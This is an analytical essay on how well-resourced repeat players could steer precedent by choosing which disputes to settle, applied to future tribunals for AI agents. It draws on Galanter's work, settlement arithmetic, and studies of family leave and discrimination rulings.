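# How well-resourced repeat players could shape precedent through disputes between AI agents

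## Precedent, settlement and disputes between AI agents

A precedent is a decided case that later decision-makers follow, or that people expect them to follow. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, judges make much of the law by deciding individual disputes. They can rule only on disputes that someone brings and does not withdraw. A party that goes to court often can therefore influence the law as well as its own results. It can pay to settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so that most of the resulting rulings favor it.

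The same possibility arises for AI agents, which are software systems that plan and carry out tasks for someone with little supervision. As people and companies hand over buying, selling and negotiating to these agents, the agents will come into conflict with people and with one another. A tribunal (any body that decides disputes, whether a state court, a private panel or an AI system) may then have to set limits on what agents may do. If tribunals do this case by case, a wealthy organisation with many agents might be able to influence those limits at the expense of people its agents do not serve.

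### How one case becomes a rule for the next

A typical common-law judgment has five parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*: the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning, the ruling that answers the question, and the result, meaning who won. The result concerns only the two parties, but the ruling also affects anyone who later comes to court with the same facts. Suppose a trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongly gives it to a person who pays nothing and doesn't suspect anything is wrong. If the court rules that a recipient who paid nothing must give the property back, the next such recipient starts from a losing position, although she had no say in the first case.

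Common-law courts must follow higher courts' precedents even when they think the earlier judges got the law wrong. A court that can overrule its own decisions usually needs a stronger reason to do so than believing the earlier decision was mistaken. In a 1922 case that arose from the failure of a rival league, the US Supreme Court held that baseball was not "commerce" and so fell outside the antitrust laws. Fifty years later, as Illinois Public Media's *Stare Decisis* recounts, the court applied that ruling to a lawsuit by Curt Flood, an outfielder for the St Louis Cardinals.

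Later courts may "distinguish" a precedent instead of following it. To do this, a court keeps all the factors in the old ruling and adds a new one, and the narrower ruling must still give the same result in the old case. For example, a later recipient of trust property who also paid nothing, but who had already used the property as security for a loan, might be allowed to keep it on that ground. The scope of the first ruling can also be unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail inside. The manufacturer was held responsible, but the ruling could have applied to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A litigant who wins a precedent may find later that it covers less than they hoped.

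### Why most disputes leave no rule

Most cases that judges decide create no precedent, because the parties agree on the law and the court only has to decide whose account of the facts to accept.

A settlement, in which the parties end the dispute by agreement, also normally leaves no rule for later courts to follow or distinguish, because no court has decided the disputed question of law. Parties often keep the terms secret as well, so the next claimant may not learn what the last one got.

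Settling is usually sensible. Litigation takes both sides' money and time, and neither can be sure of the outcome. If they roughly agree on what a court would award, some payment will leave both better off than litigating would. Neither has to consider the value that a ruling would have had for others with the same problem.

Trials are rare. The U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* counts 407,379 civil cases that ended in the federal district courts in the year to 30 September 2025. Only 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, compared with 4.3% in 1990. The others did not necessarily all settle, because claimants sometimes give up, and judges can dismiss claims or rule on a point of law without a trial. But in 60,674 of the cases, about 15%, the court took no action, so at least those cannot have produced a ruling.

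### Repeat players, one-shotters and principals

The American legal scholar Marc Galanter gave two kinds of litigant their usual names in an essay of the 1970s. A repeat player expects many similar disputes, so it cares about the rule as well as the result of each one. A one-shotter expects only one such dispute and cares only about its result. According to the summary of the essay in Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, repeat players tend to be fairly wealthy institutions and one-shotters tend to have few resources, but the match is only approximate. Expecting to return gives a party a reason to care about the rule, whatever its wealth, and money makes it easier to act on that reason.

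Galanter argued that repeat players can gain by conducting litigation differently from one-shotters. For example, they can "play for rules", choosing which cases to settle and which to fight for their effect on future law. Many people with a grievance never bring a case, so their disputes, like settled ones, leave no rule. They "lump it", in the phrase Advicenow reports, because they lack information or access, or judge the gain too small for the trouble.

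The law of agency supplies the other pair of terms. In its standard American statement, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control, and the other person is the principal. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this body of law to AI systems such as Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and which could order groceries or book flights through a web browser. For AI agents, then, the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A non-principal is anyone affected by an AI agent that does not act for them. (Usage varies a little. The developer Anthropic counts itself among the principals of its Claude models, along with the businesses that build on them and the people who use them.)

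Kolt is mostly concerned with whether agents will reliably, safely and ethically pursue the goals that users set for them. One of his examples is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without saying which methods are acceptable. Playing for rules is a different problem because it can arise even when the agent is obedient. An agent that served its principal perfectly, and handled every dispute with the principal's long-term interest in mind, could harm non-principals more than a clumsy agent could.

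### The property firm and the householders

In a hypothetical example, a property firm that wants to buy houses runs thousands of AI agents to approach the people living in them. A general rule forbids all AI agents from putting undue pressure on a person they do not act for. Some householders have their own AI agent to deal with the firm, so the dispute is between two agents, while others deal with the firm themselves. In both cases, the householder is a non-principal of the firm's agents and a one-shotter, while the firm is a repeat player.

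Every dispute lies on a scale from 0, a polite offer, to 1, a threat. The phrase "undue pressure" puts the line between allowed and forbidden conduct somewhere in the middle but doesn't specify where. Suppose a tribunal has decided only two cases. It allowed an agent's conduct at 0.3, a run of reminders in a single week, and condemned conduct at 0.8, where an agent falsely told a householder that all her neighbours had sold. If the tribunal is consistent, anything milder than 0.3 is allowed and anything harsher than 0.8 is forbidden, but nobody yet knows where between them the line falls.

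Now a dispute comes up over conduct at 0.5. If the tribunal allows the conduct, the firm's agents can push that hard with every householder from then on, but if the tribunal condemns it, they have to stay below 0.5. The householder in the case would probably be happy with a decent payment and an end to the messages. The householders whom the agents have not yet approached have the most at stake, but none of them is a party to the dispute.

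In real disputes, the pressure an agent puts on a person depends on how often it calls, whether it tells the truth, and how frail or frightened the person is. A later tribunal could use any of these factors to distinguish an earlier case, so reducing them to a single number makes the firm's task look easier than it would be in practice.

Can the firm move the line by choosing which disputes to settle and which to fight, and if so, what would stop it? Much depends on the case-selection rule, which determines which disputes get a precedent-setting decision and whether the parties can prevent one. Where a settlement always ends the matter, the firm can avoid a ruling in any case it dislikes by paying the householder to settle, provided the householder agrees. That gets harder if the tribunal may rule after the parties have settled, or if it picks the cases itself. Alternatively, someone could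 set the line in a written rule instead of leaving it to the tribunal.

### Adjudicated constraints and codified rules

The ban on undue pressure is an adjudicated constraint, meaning a limit on what AI agents may do whose content is settled by deciding disputes. The ban is written down, but a reader can't tell from its wording whether 0.5 is allowed. A codified rule is a limit that a rule-making body writes down in advance in general terms. For the property firm, a codified rule might limit an agent to contacting a householder at most twice a month and never after eight in the evening, and require it to stop when asked.

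Developers already write rules of this kind for their models, though not specifically for disputes between agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines root-level rules with defaults that users or developers can override. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic made public on 21 January 2026, as Lawfare notes, relies more on values and judgment but keeps a short list of things the model must never do.

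People want codified rules because they give advance notice. The firm can read the rule before it sends out its agents, and the householder can check whether the fourth message this month broke it. Adjudicated constraints give less notice, because the firm in the first case at 0.5 learns where the line was only after crossing it, and the householder only after putting up with the pressure. When a common-law court overrules an old precedent, the change normally applies to the past as well as the future, so even someone who had studied the earlier cases can be caught out.

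The argument for adjudicated constraints is that they can fit cases nobody foresaw. The rule about two contacts a month does not cover an agent that contacts the householder's employer instead. Anthropic similarly says of its own document that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, and make violations easier to spot, but often fail to anticipate a situation and do harm when followed rigidly. Anthropic is comparing rules with the model's own judgment, not with case law, so this supports only the claim that rules miss cases. Anthropic also thinks firm rules make most sense where their absence would give someone an incentive to manipulate the model. If that reasoning also applies to tribunals, which is an inference, the prospect of repeat players steering the cases favours codifying the constraints. This is not decisive, because a wealthy firm can also lobby the people who write the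 rules.

Codified law and judge-made law are hard to separate in practice. French law on civil wrongs formally rests on five fairly short articles of the Civil Code, and a French court must cite at least one of them when it decides such a case. Yet lawyers regularly cite a vast body of earlier decisions about what those articles mean, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that judges have in substance made part of this law. If a codified rule for AI agents left much to interpret, judges could end up making part of that law too.

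### What exists today

A person or company can already sue another in an ordinary court over what an AI agent did, but the agent itself cannot sue anyone. For now, a householder's claim over the actions of a firm's agent would be against the firm. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that a company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and that no such system of identity and registration exists for AI agents. The paper considers either tying each agent to a formally identified person or organisation that answers for it, or making agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize.

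Private dispute resolution is also well established, mainly as arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker issue a binding award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), with its international division, now has an AI system that drafts awards in construction disputes argued on documents alone. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and issues the award, according to Akin's *International Arbitration*. Those disputes are between people or companies, but the AAA and the firm Integra Ledger have also launched a Legal Context Protocol for deals between agents. According to The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*, it is meant to give such deals verifiable terms, a legal jurisdiction and a path to recourse, which they typically lack at present. Arbitrators mostly work in private and do not usually bind later arbitrators, so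 a firm that won every arbitration would still set little precedent.

Several projects go further and propose tribunals for the agents themselves. The GenLayer Foundation and 26 companies launched Internet Court on 10 July 2026 as an open standard for resolving disputes between transacting agents, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). A listing at Heurist (2026) describes the procedure used in an earlier version, which ran on a test network. If both parties agree on the outcome, the case ends immediately. If they disagree, they submit evidence and an AI jury names one of them as the winner or returns "undetermined". Under that design, the parties can always prevent a decision by agreeing, and a bare verdict contains no ruling that could serve as precedent. The verdicts' legal force is also uncertain, since the foundation did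 not confirm to COIN360 that Internet Court will have binding enforcement power, and no legal jurisdiction has been named.

Other schemes exist only as prototypes or on paper. ETHGlobal's *Tribunal* is a showcase project for an AI court with several judges, and a proposal in Lawfare would have courts interpret the constitutions of AI models. *ADRP* (2026), a draft protocol for agent disputes, provides for a body of precedents, but it is one individual's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it as a standard. Under the draft, agents may flag a problem, but only their principals may file a dispute, for a fee. In the September revision, a flag expires if the principal does not take it up in time, while the April version treats silence as approval. A householder who overlooked the notice would therefore give up the complaint without having decided to.

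No tribunal is known to be making binding precedent for AI agents. The evidence on how repeat players try to shape precedent comes from human courts, mathematical models and simulations, so any conclusion about a tribunal for AI agents is an inference.

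## Galanter's argument and the arithmetic of settling or fighting

In a 1974 essay, Marc Galanter asked when going to court can make a society more equal. The essay is openly conjectural, drawn from "commonplaces and less than systematic gleanings from the literature". He imagined a legal system like the American one, where courts have too little time to hear every dispute and so allow or even encourage settlement. He started his analysis with the people in the system, whereas most writers on law started with the rules and worked down to the people.

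Galanter listed nine advantages that repeat players have over one-shotters. Some only help with the case in hand. For example, the repeat player probably wrote the contract and may know the court clerk. The rest affect what the rules are and whether they make a difference in practice.

### Playing for rules in court

A repeat player has good reason to lobby the people who write the rules, because those rules will keep applying to it. It can also seek favorable rules in court. Galanter divided the outcome of a case into a tangible part, such as money, and a rule part, the effect on later cases. When two parents fight over custody of their only child, they care about the tangible part alone. A tax authority pursuing one boxer for unpaid taxes may care more about the rule, since it deals with many other taxpayers.

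Galanter therefore expected repeat players to pursue favorable rules while one-shotters took the money, so that precedents would tend to favor repeat players. This can happen even if a court doesn't admit that it is making rules, as long as one result affects the next in a way the repeat player can predict. An AI tribunal that disclaimed precedent but tried to decide similar cases the same way would probably meet that condition, though this is an inference.

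Galanter's best example comes from Stewart Macaulay's study of American car manufacturers and their dealers. Dealers dropped by a manufacturer could sue under the Good Faith Act, and the manufacturers wanted the courts to interpret it in their favor. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000. It fought the cases where the facts were bad for the dealer and settled the ones where they were good. The dealers' lawyers often worked for a share of the winnings, so they could not spend nearly as much on one case. Macaulay concluded that this produced a run of cases favorable to the manufacturers.

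The figures Galanter gives for the US government are weaker evidence. The Solicitor General, who controls the government's appeals to the Supreme Court, approved appeals of only a tenth of the government's eligible defeats, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, but appellants in general won about two-thirds. The office's expertise and good standing with the justices could easily explain a difference that small.

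Galanter accepted that legal tradition, outside ideas and judges' own preferences shape the law alongside the parties' tactics, though only through the disputes that the parties bring. Organisations also fail to follow their own best strategy. Insurance companies sometimes fight large claims that they ought to settle, because the employee who approved the payment would risk their career. An AI agent has no career to protect, so it might follow a settlement policy more closely than an employee would, though that is a guess.

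Winning a good rule may not help one-shotters much. After tenants in Detroit gained new defences against eviction, landlords still got everything they asked for in 97% of cases, and tenants raised the new defences in only 3%. Repeat players are better at telling which rules will change anything in practice, and they can accept losing on the others.

### Repeat play is not the same as wealth

Galanter's ideal repeat player expects more disputes, has little at stake in any one case, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. Real parties often have only some of these features. He thought the most common repeat player in the courts was the alcoholic whom the police arrested repeatedly. Such a person had too little money to bargain or to plan for future cases. A rich criminal defendant is usually a one-shotter. Governments are repeat players that sometimes act for the poor.

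Money mainly helps a party take risks. Someone who could lose their house in a lawsuit will try to avoid the worst outcome, even if that means accepting a poor offer. A company with a thousand similar cases can lose some of them badly and still come out ahead.

One-shotters have one advantage because they never have to deal with the other side again. A householder who would rather see the property firm condemned than take its money is hard to buy off. Galanter accepted that repeat players would gain less from settling in a population that cared a lot about official vindication, but he doubted that Americans did. In a survey of Detroit residents, most just wanted their most serious problem solved, and the share who wanted justice or vindication of their legal rights ranged from none for landlord disputes to 31% for discrimination.

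### Organising the one-shotters

Galanter thought reformers already had plenty of favourable rules but lacked parties able to pursue a long-run strategy. His remedy was for one-shotters to gain that ability by organising. Tenants could form a union, songwriters could let an association collect their performance fees, and a group such as the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, could sponsor cases. A public official could also press claims that individuals would never bring.

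Galanter quotes a lawyer for Mobilization for Youth who said he lost the chance to change the law if the welfare department paid off a single claimant. But if he brought a thousand cases and the department had to pay off all of them, he said, its practice changed even though the written law stayed the same.

Organising is hard when a group is large and each member has little to gain, or when people keep changing sides, as home buyers do when they become sellers. Even a successful organisation may neglect individual members, as unions sometimes do. The householders whom the property firm's agents contact are scattered strangers, so they would be hard to organise by hand. AI agents acting for many householders might pool their complaints easily, but the company running those agents would then be the repeat player, and its interests might differ from the householders' interests.

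### A claim worth 10

Suppose a householder has a claim worth 10 against the property firm and would win at trial with probability p. Both sides know p, and a trial costs almost nothing. If the firm loses, the precedent will cost it a further 100 in future cases, and if it wins, the precedent will be worth 100 to it. The householder, as a one-shotter, has no stake in future cases.

At trial, the firm loses 110 with probability p and gains 100 with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 110p − 100(1 − p) = 210p − 100. The trial is worth 10p to the householder. The firm would pay up to 210p − 100 to settle, and she would accept no less than 10p, so they can settle when 210p − 100 ≥ 10p, which means p is at least 0.5.

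| Householder's chance of winning | Expected cost of trial to the firm | Value of trial to the householder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −79 (a gain) | 1 | Trial |
| 0.3 | −37 (a gain) | 3 | Trial |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | Settlement |
| 0.7 | 47 | 7 | Settlement |
| 0.9 | 89 | 9 | Settlement |

When p is 0.7, any payment between 7 and 47 leaves both better off than a trial would. The householder might get several times what her claim is worth, but settling leaves later householders without a ruling that would probably have helped them.

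If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all claims settle. The claims that go to a decision have p between 0 and 0.5, averaging 0.25, so claimants win 25% of decided cases. They would have won 50% if every claim had gone to trial. Each ruling may be correct, and nobody has misled the tribunal, but anyone who read only the rulings would think that householders usually had bad claims.

If every claim went to trial, the firm's gains and losses from precedent would cancel out on average. By choosing which claims to settle, the firm gains an average of 25 per claim, provided it can settle for the least that each householder would accept. If the firm and the householders split the benefit of settling equally, the firm's average gain falls to 12.5 per claim, and the other 12.5 goes to the householders who settle.

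### When both sides care about the rule

If the householder is replaced by an association that will bring all the future claims, the association's stakes are the opposite of the firm's. It gains 100 in later cases if it wins this one and loses 100 if it doesn't. The trial is then worth 110p − 100(1 − p), or 210p − 100, to the association, and it costs the firm the same amount. Even a tiny trial cost makes both sides prefer to avoid a trial, whatever p is. They settle every claim, or the association drops the weak ones and they settle the rest, so the tribunal never makes a rule.

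More generally, let F be the firm's stake in the rule and C the claimant's. The value of the claim cancels out, so the parties settle when (F − C)(2p − 1) is zero or more. If the firm has more at stake, it settles the strong claims and fights the weak ones. If the claimant has more at stake, the reverse happens, and claimants win 75% of decided cases. If trials have a real cost, every claim settles unless the difference between F and C exceeds the two sides' combined costs.

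The bias therefore comes from unequal stakes in the rule. Wealth isn't in the formula, but it affects the stakes. A firm with thousands of agents will have more future disputes, which makes F larger, and it can also afford to pay 47 for a claim worth 10.

A class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint, can equalise the stakes by bringing the future claims into the present case. Galanter valued class actions for a different reason, that they make the stakes too large for a company to gamble with. He also cited a claimants' lawyer who had seen "nothing so conducive to settlement of complex litigation". If class actions do lead to settlement, they may protect people from skewed precedents without giving them any precedent. In the householders' case, the gap between 0.3 and 0.8 would remain.

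Galanter also expected few lawsuits between repeat players, because companies that want to go on doing business together work things out informally. When they did go to court, he expected heavy spending, many appeals and rapid development of the law. Such lawsuits are most likely when the parties disagree about values, when one of them is a government, or when they won't deal with each other again.

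### What changes when the assumptions fail

The 25% result depends on several assumptions, some more than others. The table changes one assumption at a time in the original example.

| Change to the example | Claims that reach a decision | Share that claimants win |
|---|---|---|
| None | p below 0.5 | 25% |
| Both sides overrate their chances by 0.1 | p below 0.61 | About 30% |
| A trial costs each side 1 | p from 0.1 to 0.49 | About 30% |
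| Judges raise every claimant's chance by 0.1 | p below 0.4 | 30% |
| Each settlement costs the firm 50 in later claims | p below 0.75 | 37.5% |
| The law already favors the firm, so a win adds nothing | None | No rulings |
| The law is already against the firm, so a loss changes nothing | All | 50% |

The parties may not agree on p. Barzel (2000), in *Dispute and Its Resolution*, notes that they favor going to court when both are too optimistic. In the example, this optimism sends some stronger claims to trial, but the firm still settles the best ones. If each side stood to gain exactly what the other would lose, the same optimism would send every claim to trial, and claimants would win half.

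George Priest and Benjamin Klein reached a similar figure in 1984 with a different argument. According to Depoorter and Rubin, in *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, their model implies that a dispute is more likely to reach judgment when it is very uncertain how the legal standard applies. If both sides predict the result equally well, each wins about half the time and the law develops without bias. This result is compatible with the 25% figure because that figure comes from giving one side a larger stake in the rule.

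Hylton (2005), in *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution*, showed that the law can shift towards the better-informed side without any effort by judges. In his model, informed parties tend to settle when their case is bad and go to judgment when it is good. A firm that had seen thousands of similar disputes would probably be better informed than a householder, so it might benefit from this even if it never thought about precedent.

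The example also assumes that a single case can move the rule, and by the same amount in either direction. If it takes ten cases to move the rule, the firm has less at stake in each one, but it still settles at 0.5 and above, as long as its stake is much larger than the cost of a trial. The firm's choices change more if a win and a loss move the rule by different amounts. A firm that the law already favors settles everything, because a trial can only make the law worse for it. A firm with the law against it fights every claim it isn't certain to lose. It may lose half of these cases, which looks fair, but it can start settling once it has won the precedent it wants.

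Judges who suspect the firm of choosing which claims reach trial might favour claimants to compensate. If everyone knows this, the firm responds by settling more claims. In the example, raising every claimant's chance of winning by 0.1 means claimants would win almost 60% of claims if all of them went to trial, but they win only 30% of the claims that do. Later judges might counter the firm better by giving less weight to a run of wins by the same party, because the firm would then have less at stake in each case.

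Finally, the firm may not be able to settle quietly. Galanter had heard that settlements in car injury cases had "a kind of precedent value", because the lawyers told each other what insurers paid. When news of a settlement encourages other people to claim, settling strong cases costs the firm more, so it fights more of them. A claimant with a weak case can also give up, which deprives the firm of an easy win.

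### Whether bad rules correct themselves

Economists who studied case law in the 1970s were more hopeful. Richard Posner had argued that judge-made law tends to be efficient, meaning roughly that it keeps the total cost to everyone as low as possible. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest separately proposed that litigants could make the law efficient even if judges weren't trying to.

In Rubin's version, an inefficient rule costs one side more than it benefits the other. If the side it hurts expects more disputes, it will suffer that loss repeatedly, so it keeps challenging the rule until a court replaces it. Priest thought the same could happen even when nobody cares about precedent. An inefficient rule imposes higher costs, which raise the stakes in each dispute and make a trial more likely. Courts therefore get more chances to replace inefficient rules than efficient ones.

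Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, later set out when his own mechanism works. If both sides have a continuing interest in the rule, the law tends to become more efficient. If neither has one, nobody has a reason to litigate and the law stays as it is. If only one side has such an interest, precedents come to favor that side, whether or not this is efficient. He cited Galanter as having shown that parties like this do tend to win. His example is monopoly. A monopolist has far more to gain from keeping its position than any one customer has from ending it, so he would expect judge-made law to favor monopolies. (He thought interest groups could influence statutes in much the same way.)

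Rubin's first case is consistent with the mirror-image example. The two parties there both care about the rule but never produce one, because the rule only moves 100 from one side to the other. Suppose instead that a rule allowing more pressure is worth 100 to the firm but costs future householders 150 in total. An association that represented all of them would have the larger stake, so it would take its strong claims to trial and win precedents against the pressure, which is the efficient result. If each householder acts alone, the 150 doesn't affect anyone's decision, and which cases go to trial depends on the firm's 100. This calculation extends Rubin's argument, but it agrees with his condition that the litigants must represent everyone with a future interest in the rule.

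Sometimes the claimant's side has the continuing interest in the law. Depoorter and Rubin describe work by Rubin and Bailey on American injury lawyers, who benefit when the law makes it easier to sue and can organise to bring this about. The defendants they sue often care only about the current case. In a model by Fon and Parisi, the law increasingly favours claimants even when both sides have equal interests in future cases, because claimants choose where to sue and take their borderline cases to sympathetic judges. If a firm's contracts named the tribunal for disputes with its AI agents, the firm would choose where cases were heard instead.

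Gillian Hadfield, who later co-wrote *An Economy of AI Agents*, raised a more basic objection in 1992. In a passage quoted by Barzel, she observed that courts collect information only from litigants who have chosen activities clearly within the scope of an existing rule. People who avoided an activity because of the rule never appear in court. For example, a company might drop a useful kind of AI agent because of an early ruling, and no tribunal would learn what its customers had lost. As Rubin summarises her argument, judges could not move the law towards efficiency even if they wanted to, because they see a biased sample.

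Barzel accepts that the sample is biased but thinks the selection is useful in contract law. People who make a contract know they may end up in a dispute, so they write terms a court can interpret and litigate only what remains unclear. A ruling on one such dispute can resolve many others. He limits his analysis to contracts. It might apply to two companies whose agents trade with each other, but the householder never agreed to deal with the property firm.

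### Judges with leanings of their own

These arguments leave out what judges want. *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that judges favor certain kinds of litigant and that changing a precedent takes effort. It uses dog bites as an example, where the best rule would make the owner of a pit bull pay for every bite but the owner of a golden retriever pay only for unprovoked bites.

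The first judge hates dogs and rules that owners must always pay. Later, a golden retriever bites a man who kicked it. A judge who wanted the best rule would make an exception for provoked retrievers, but the improvement may be too small to be worth the effort. A judge who loves dogs has a stronger motive to change the rule. He decides that no owner has to pay when the victim provoked the dog, which also lets off the owners of pit bulls. The judges with the strongest views therefore make most of the changes.

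Gennaioli and Shleifer found that when judges can overrule each other, the law may swing between extremes and never settle. The law does better when judges distinguish earlier cases, because each new distinction brings in a relevant fact. Distinguishing improves the law on average, as long as changing the law isn't too hard. In a later article (2007), they found that a court is more likely to overrule a precedent the further it is from the court's own leaning. They called the conditions for reaching fully efficient law "implausibly strict".

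A repeat player can also exploit differences between judges. If the parties know who the judge is before they settle, p depends on the judge as well as the facts. The firm can then settle when the judge is unfriendly and fight an identical case when the judge is friendly, so the judges' differences don't cancel out. A tribunal could prevent this by naming the judge only after the parties can no longer settle, though the parties could still select cases based on the facts.

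Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, combined selection and judges' leanings in a single model. There are two possible rules for accidents, one under which the injurer always pays and one under which the injurer never pays. Different places start with different rules, and a rule can change only at a trial. In the long run, the share of places with the "always pays" rule is

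A ÷ (A + B)

where A is the rate of trials under "never pays" multiplied by the share of judges who favor victims, and B is the rate of trials under "always pays" multiplied by the share who favor injurers. A rule that comes to trial often has more chances of being overturned. Suppose the judges are evenly divided and "always pays" leads to twice as many trials. It then survives in a third of places. If 80% of judges favor injurers, it survives in only a ninth. The strength of precedent cancels out of the formula, so a tribunal that follows its earlier decisions more strictly reaches the same mix of rules, only more slowly.

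Miceli's litigants each have only one dispute, so applying his formula to a repeat player is an inference. If an injurer that expected many accidents settled every case under "never pays" and kept fighting under "always pays", A would fall to zero, and "never pays" would eventually take over everywhere, even if only a few judges favored injurers. The firm would not need to win most of its trials, because settling would keep courts from reconsidering the rule it liked.

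This makes it hard to detect playing for rules from win rates alone. If claimants win a quarter of decided cases, the firm may have settled the strong claims, the judges may favor firms, or most of the claims may have been weak. To tell these apart, a researcher needs information about the disputes that never reached a ruling. Catherine Albiston faced this difficulty when she studied court opinions on American family leave law.

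## Family leave law: a study of what the courts were left to decide

Under the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, many American workers can take up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave for a new child, their own serious illness or that of a close relative. According to Webber's *Families Are More Popular Than Feminism*, the employer must have at least 50 employees, and the worker must have been there for a year and worked 1,250 hours in the past year. After the leave, the employer must give the worker the same job or an equivalent one and must not retaliate.

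The Act suited a study of playing for rules because it was new. No court had yet ruled on which illnesses counted as serious, so the first rulings would matter to everyone the Act covered. A large employer could expect many more requests for leave, while a worker who had lost her job usually just wanted the job back or some money.

Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, analysed judges' opinions interpreting the Act. Galanter had mostly described the choice between settling a case and fighting it, whereas Albiston examined each point in a lawsuit where a judge might make a rule. In the Act's early years, employers won about 86% of published appeal court opinions, according to a figure from her study that Gertner (2012) quotes in *Losers' Rules*.

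### Where a lawsuit produces a ruling

Suppose a warehouse worker takes leave for an operation, returns to find that someone else has her job, and sues. The employer has two main chances to end the case before trial. It can ask the judge to dismiss the claim, arguing that the facts she alleges don't amount to a plausible breach of the law. Later, when both sides have gathered evidence, it can ask for summary judgment, arguing that no reasonable jury could find for her.

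| Stage | If the employer wins | If the worker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | The case ends with written reasons, and she can appeal | The case continues, often without a written opinion |
| Summary judgment | The case ends with written reasons, and she can appeal | The case goes on towards trial, often after a one-word order |
| Jury trial | A verdict without reasons | A verdict without reasons |
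| Appeal | Usually a written opinion | Usually a written opinion |

The employer can offer to settle at any point. If the employee's claim is strong, the employer has good reason to settle just after the judge denies summary judgment, because a jury will decide next. It usually can't appeal the denial right away, so no higher court rules on the question either. Once she settles, the case leaves behind only an order denying summary judgment. If her claim is weak, the judge grants summary judgment and explains why her illness wasn't serious enough, or why she asked for leave too late. Other employers' lawyers can then cite that explanation.

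Albiston called this the paradox of losing by winning. Workers use the Act to get what they need, but when they succeed, their experience is often missing from the cases in which judges decide what the right means. As with the householders' settlements, this leaves later claimants worse off. Albiston concluded that the courts' role in resolving disputes had become separate from their role in making law, and she thought this raised questions about the law's legitimacy.

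*Mobilizing Rights in the Courts*, a chapter of Albiston's later book (2010), explains why a public ruling would be worth having. Workers negotiate leave with their managers one at a time and mostly in private, so workplace customs change slowly. A court can publicly declare that taking leave is legitimate, and in theory one worker can obtain that declaration without political influence or a movement behind her. Whether she gets it depends partly on the courts' procedural rules.

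An employer that has lost a case in a written ruling could offer the worker a generous settlement if she joins it in asking the appeal court to erase the ruling. In *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), which Albiston cites, the Supreme Court held that a settlement does not normally justify erasing a ruling. So American litigants can easily prevent a ruling by settling early, but they have more trouble erasing one afterwards. The designers of a tribunal for AI agents would also have to decide whether parties who settle can have a ruling erased.

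### Why judges write up one side's wins

Nancy Gertner was a federal judge in Massachusetts for seventeen years. Her essay is mainly about discrimination law, where workers also sue their employers and the cases go through the same stages. At an annual panel, a lawyer asked the judges why federal courts were so hostile to discrimination claims. One after another, they answered that they were only following the law. Gertner disagreed and blamed the problem partly on which rulings judges write up.

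When a judge grants summary judgment to an employer, the case ends and the judge must explain the decision. The federal rule also calls for reasons when the judge refuses, but Gertner reports that the judge typically just writes "denied". Few judges have time to write more. At one training session on managing caseloads, a senior judge told the others that if they wrote a decision, they had failed.

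Workers could in theory win written rulings by seeking summary judgment themselves. But while an employer only needs to defeat one part of the claim, workers would have to prove every part, including the employer's intent, from undisputed facts. Workers file just 8 or 9% of the summary judgment motions in discrimination cases. Judges grant more than 70% of the motions in these cases at least in part, compared with about 60% across all civil cases in the same federal research.

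This habit could produce a lopsided set of opinions even if nobody settled. Suppose employers ask for summary judgment in 100 cases and judges grant half of the requests. If the judges write up every grant but only one refusal in ten, they produce 55 opinions. Employers win 50 of them, or 91%, although judges granted only half of their requests.

### How weak cases make rules for strong ones

Gertner argues that one-sided opinions can affect cases with different facts, because judges turn them into shortcuts, which she calls Losers' Rules, and later judges apply these shortcuts without much regard to context.

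Her main example is the rule about "stray remarks". In a 1989 Supreme Court case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that some remarks, such as those by people who had no part in the decision, were not direct evidence of discrimination, but she didn't write that they were never evidence. Some early cases that used the idea were very weak. In one, a supervisor had said just once that he "needed younger blood". But a court later used the same idea to discount a racial slur about a worker, even though it came from the supervisor who had decided to dismiss her. Some courts have suggested that a jury should not hear stray remarks.

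Another shortcut protects an employer whose reason for dismissing someone was mistaken, as long as the employer honestly believed it. One case Gertner cites for this, *Kariotis v. Navistar* (1997), also appears in Albiston's article on family leave. A third shortcut is to assume that a manager who hired someone from a minority group would not later discriminate against them. Gertner objects that a prejudice that didn't affect the hiring may still come out once the person starts work.

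In the example of the property firm and the householders, every ruling could be correct, and the bias came only from which disputes led to rulings. Gertner describes a worse effect, in which the weak cases also change the test that judges apply to the strong ones. If a tribunal's first ten opinions all concerned householders who had each received one polite reminder, it might start to treat reminders as harmless, and then apply that view to someone who had received forty in a week.

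That step from human judges to a tribunal for AI agents is an inference, and part of Gertner's explanation is psychological. She thinks judges who read about one failed claim after another find it hard to picture a good one. In her view, they come to believe that most claims are trivial, so they worry more about wrongly accusing an employer than about turning away a worker who suffered discrimination. An AI judge that learned from the same opinions might acquire the same expectation, but her essay contains no evidence either way. Albiston was also cautious, explaining only how early opinions might affect later interpretations of the Act.

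### Other explanations for the 86%

Albiston's figure is good evidence of what the early appellate opinions contained, and a lawyer advising a worker at the time would have had to work with those opinions. It is much weaker evidence of why employers won so often.

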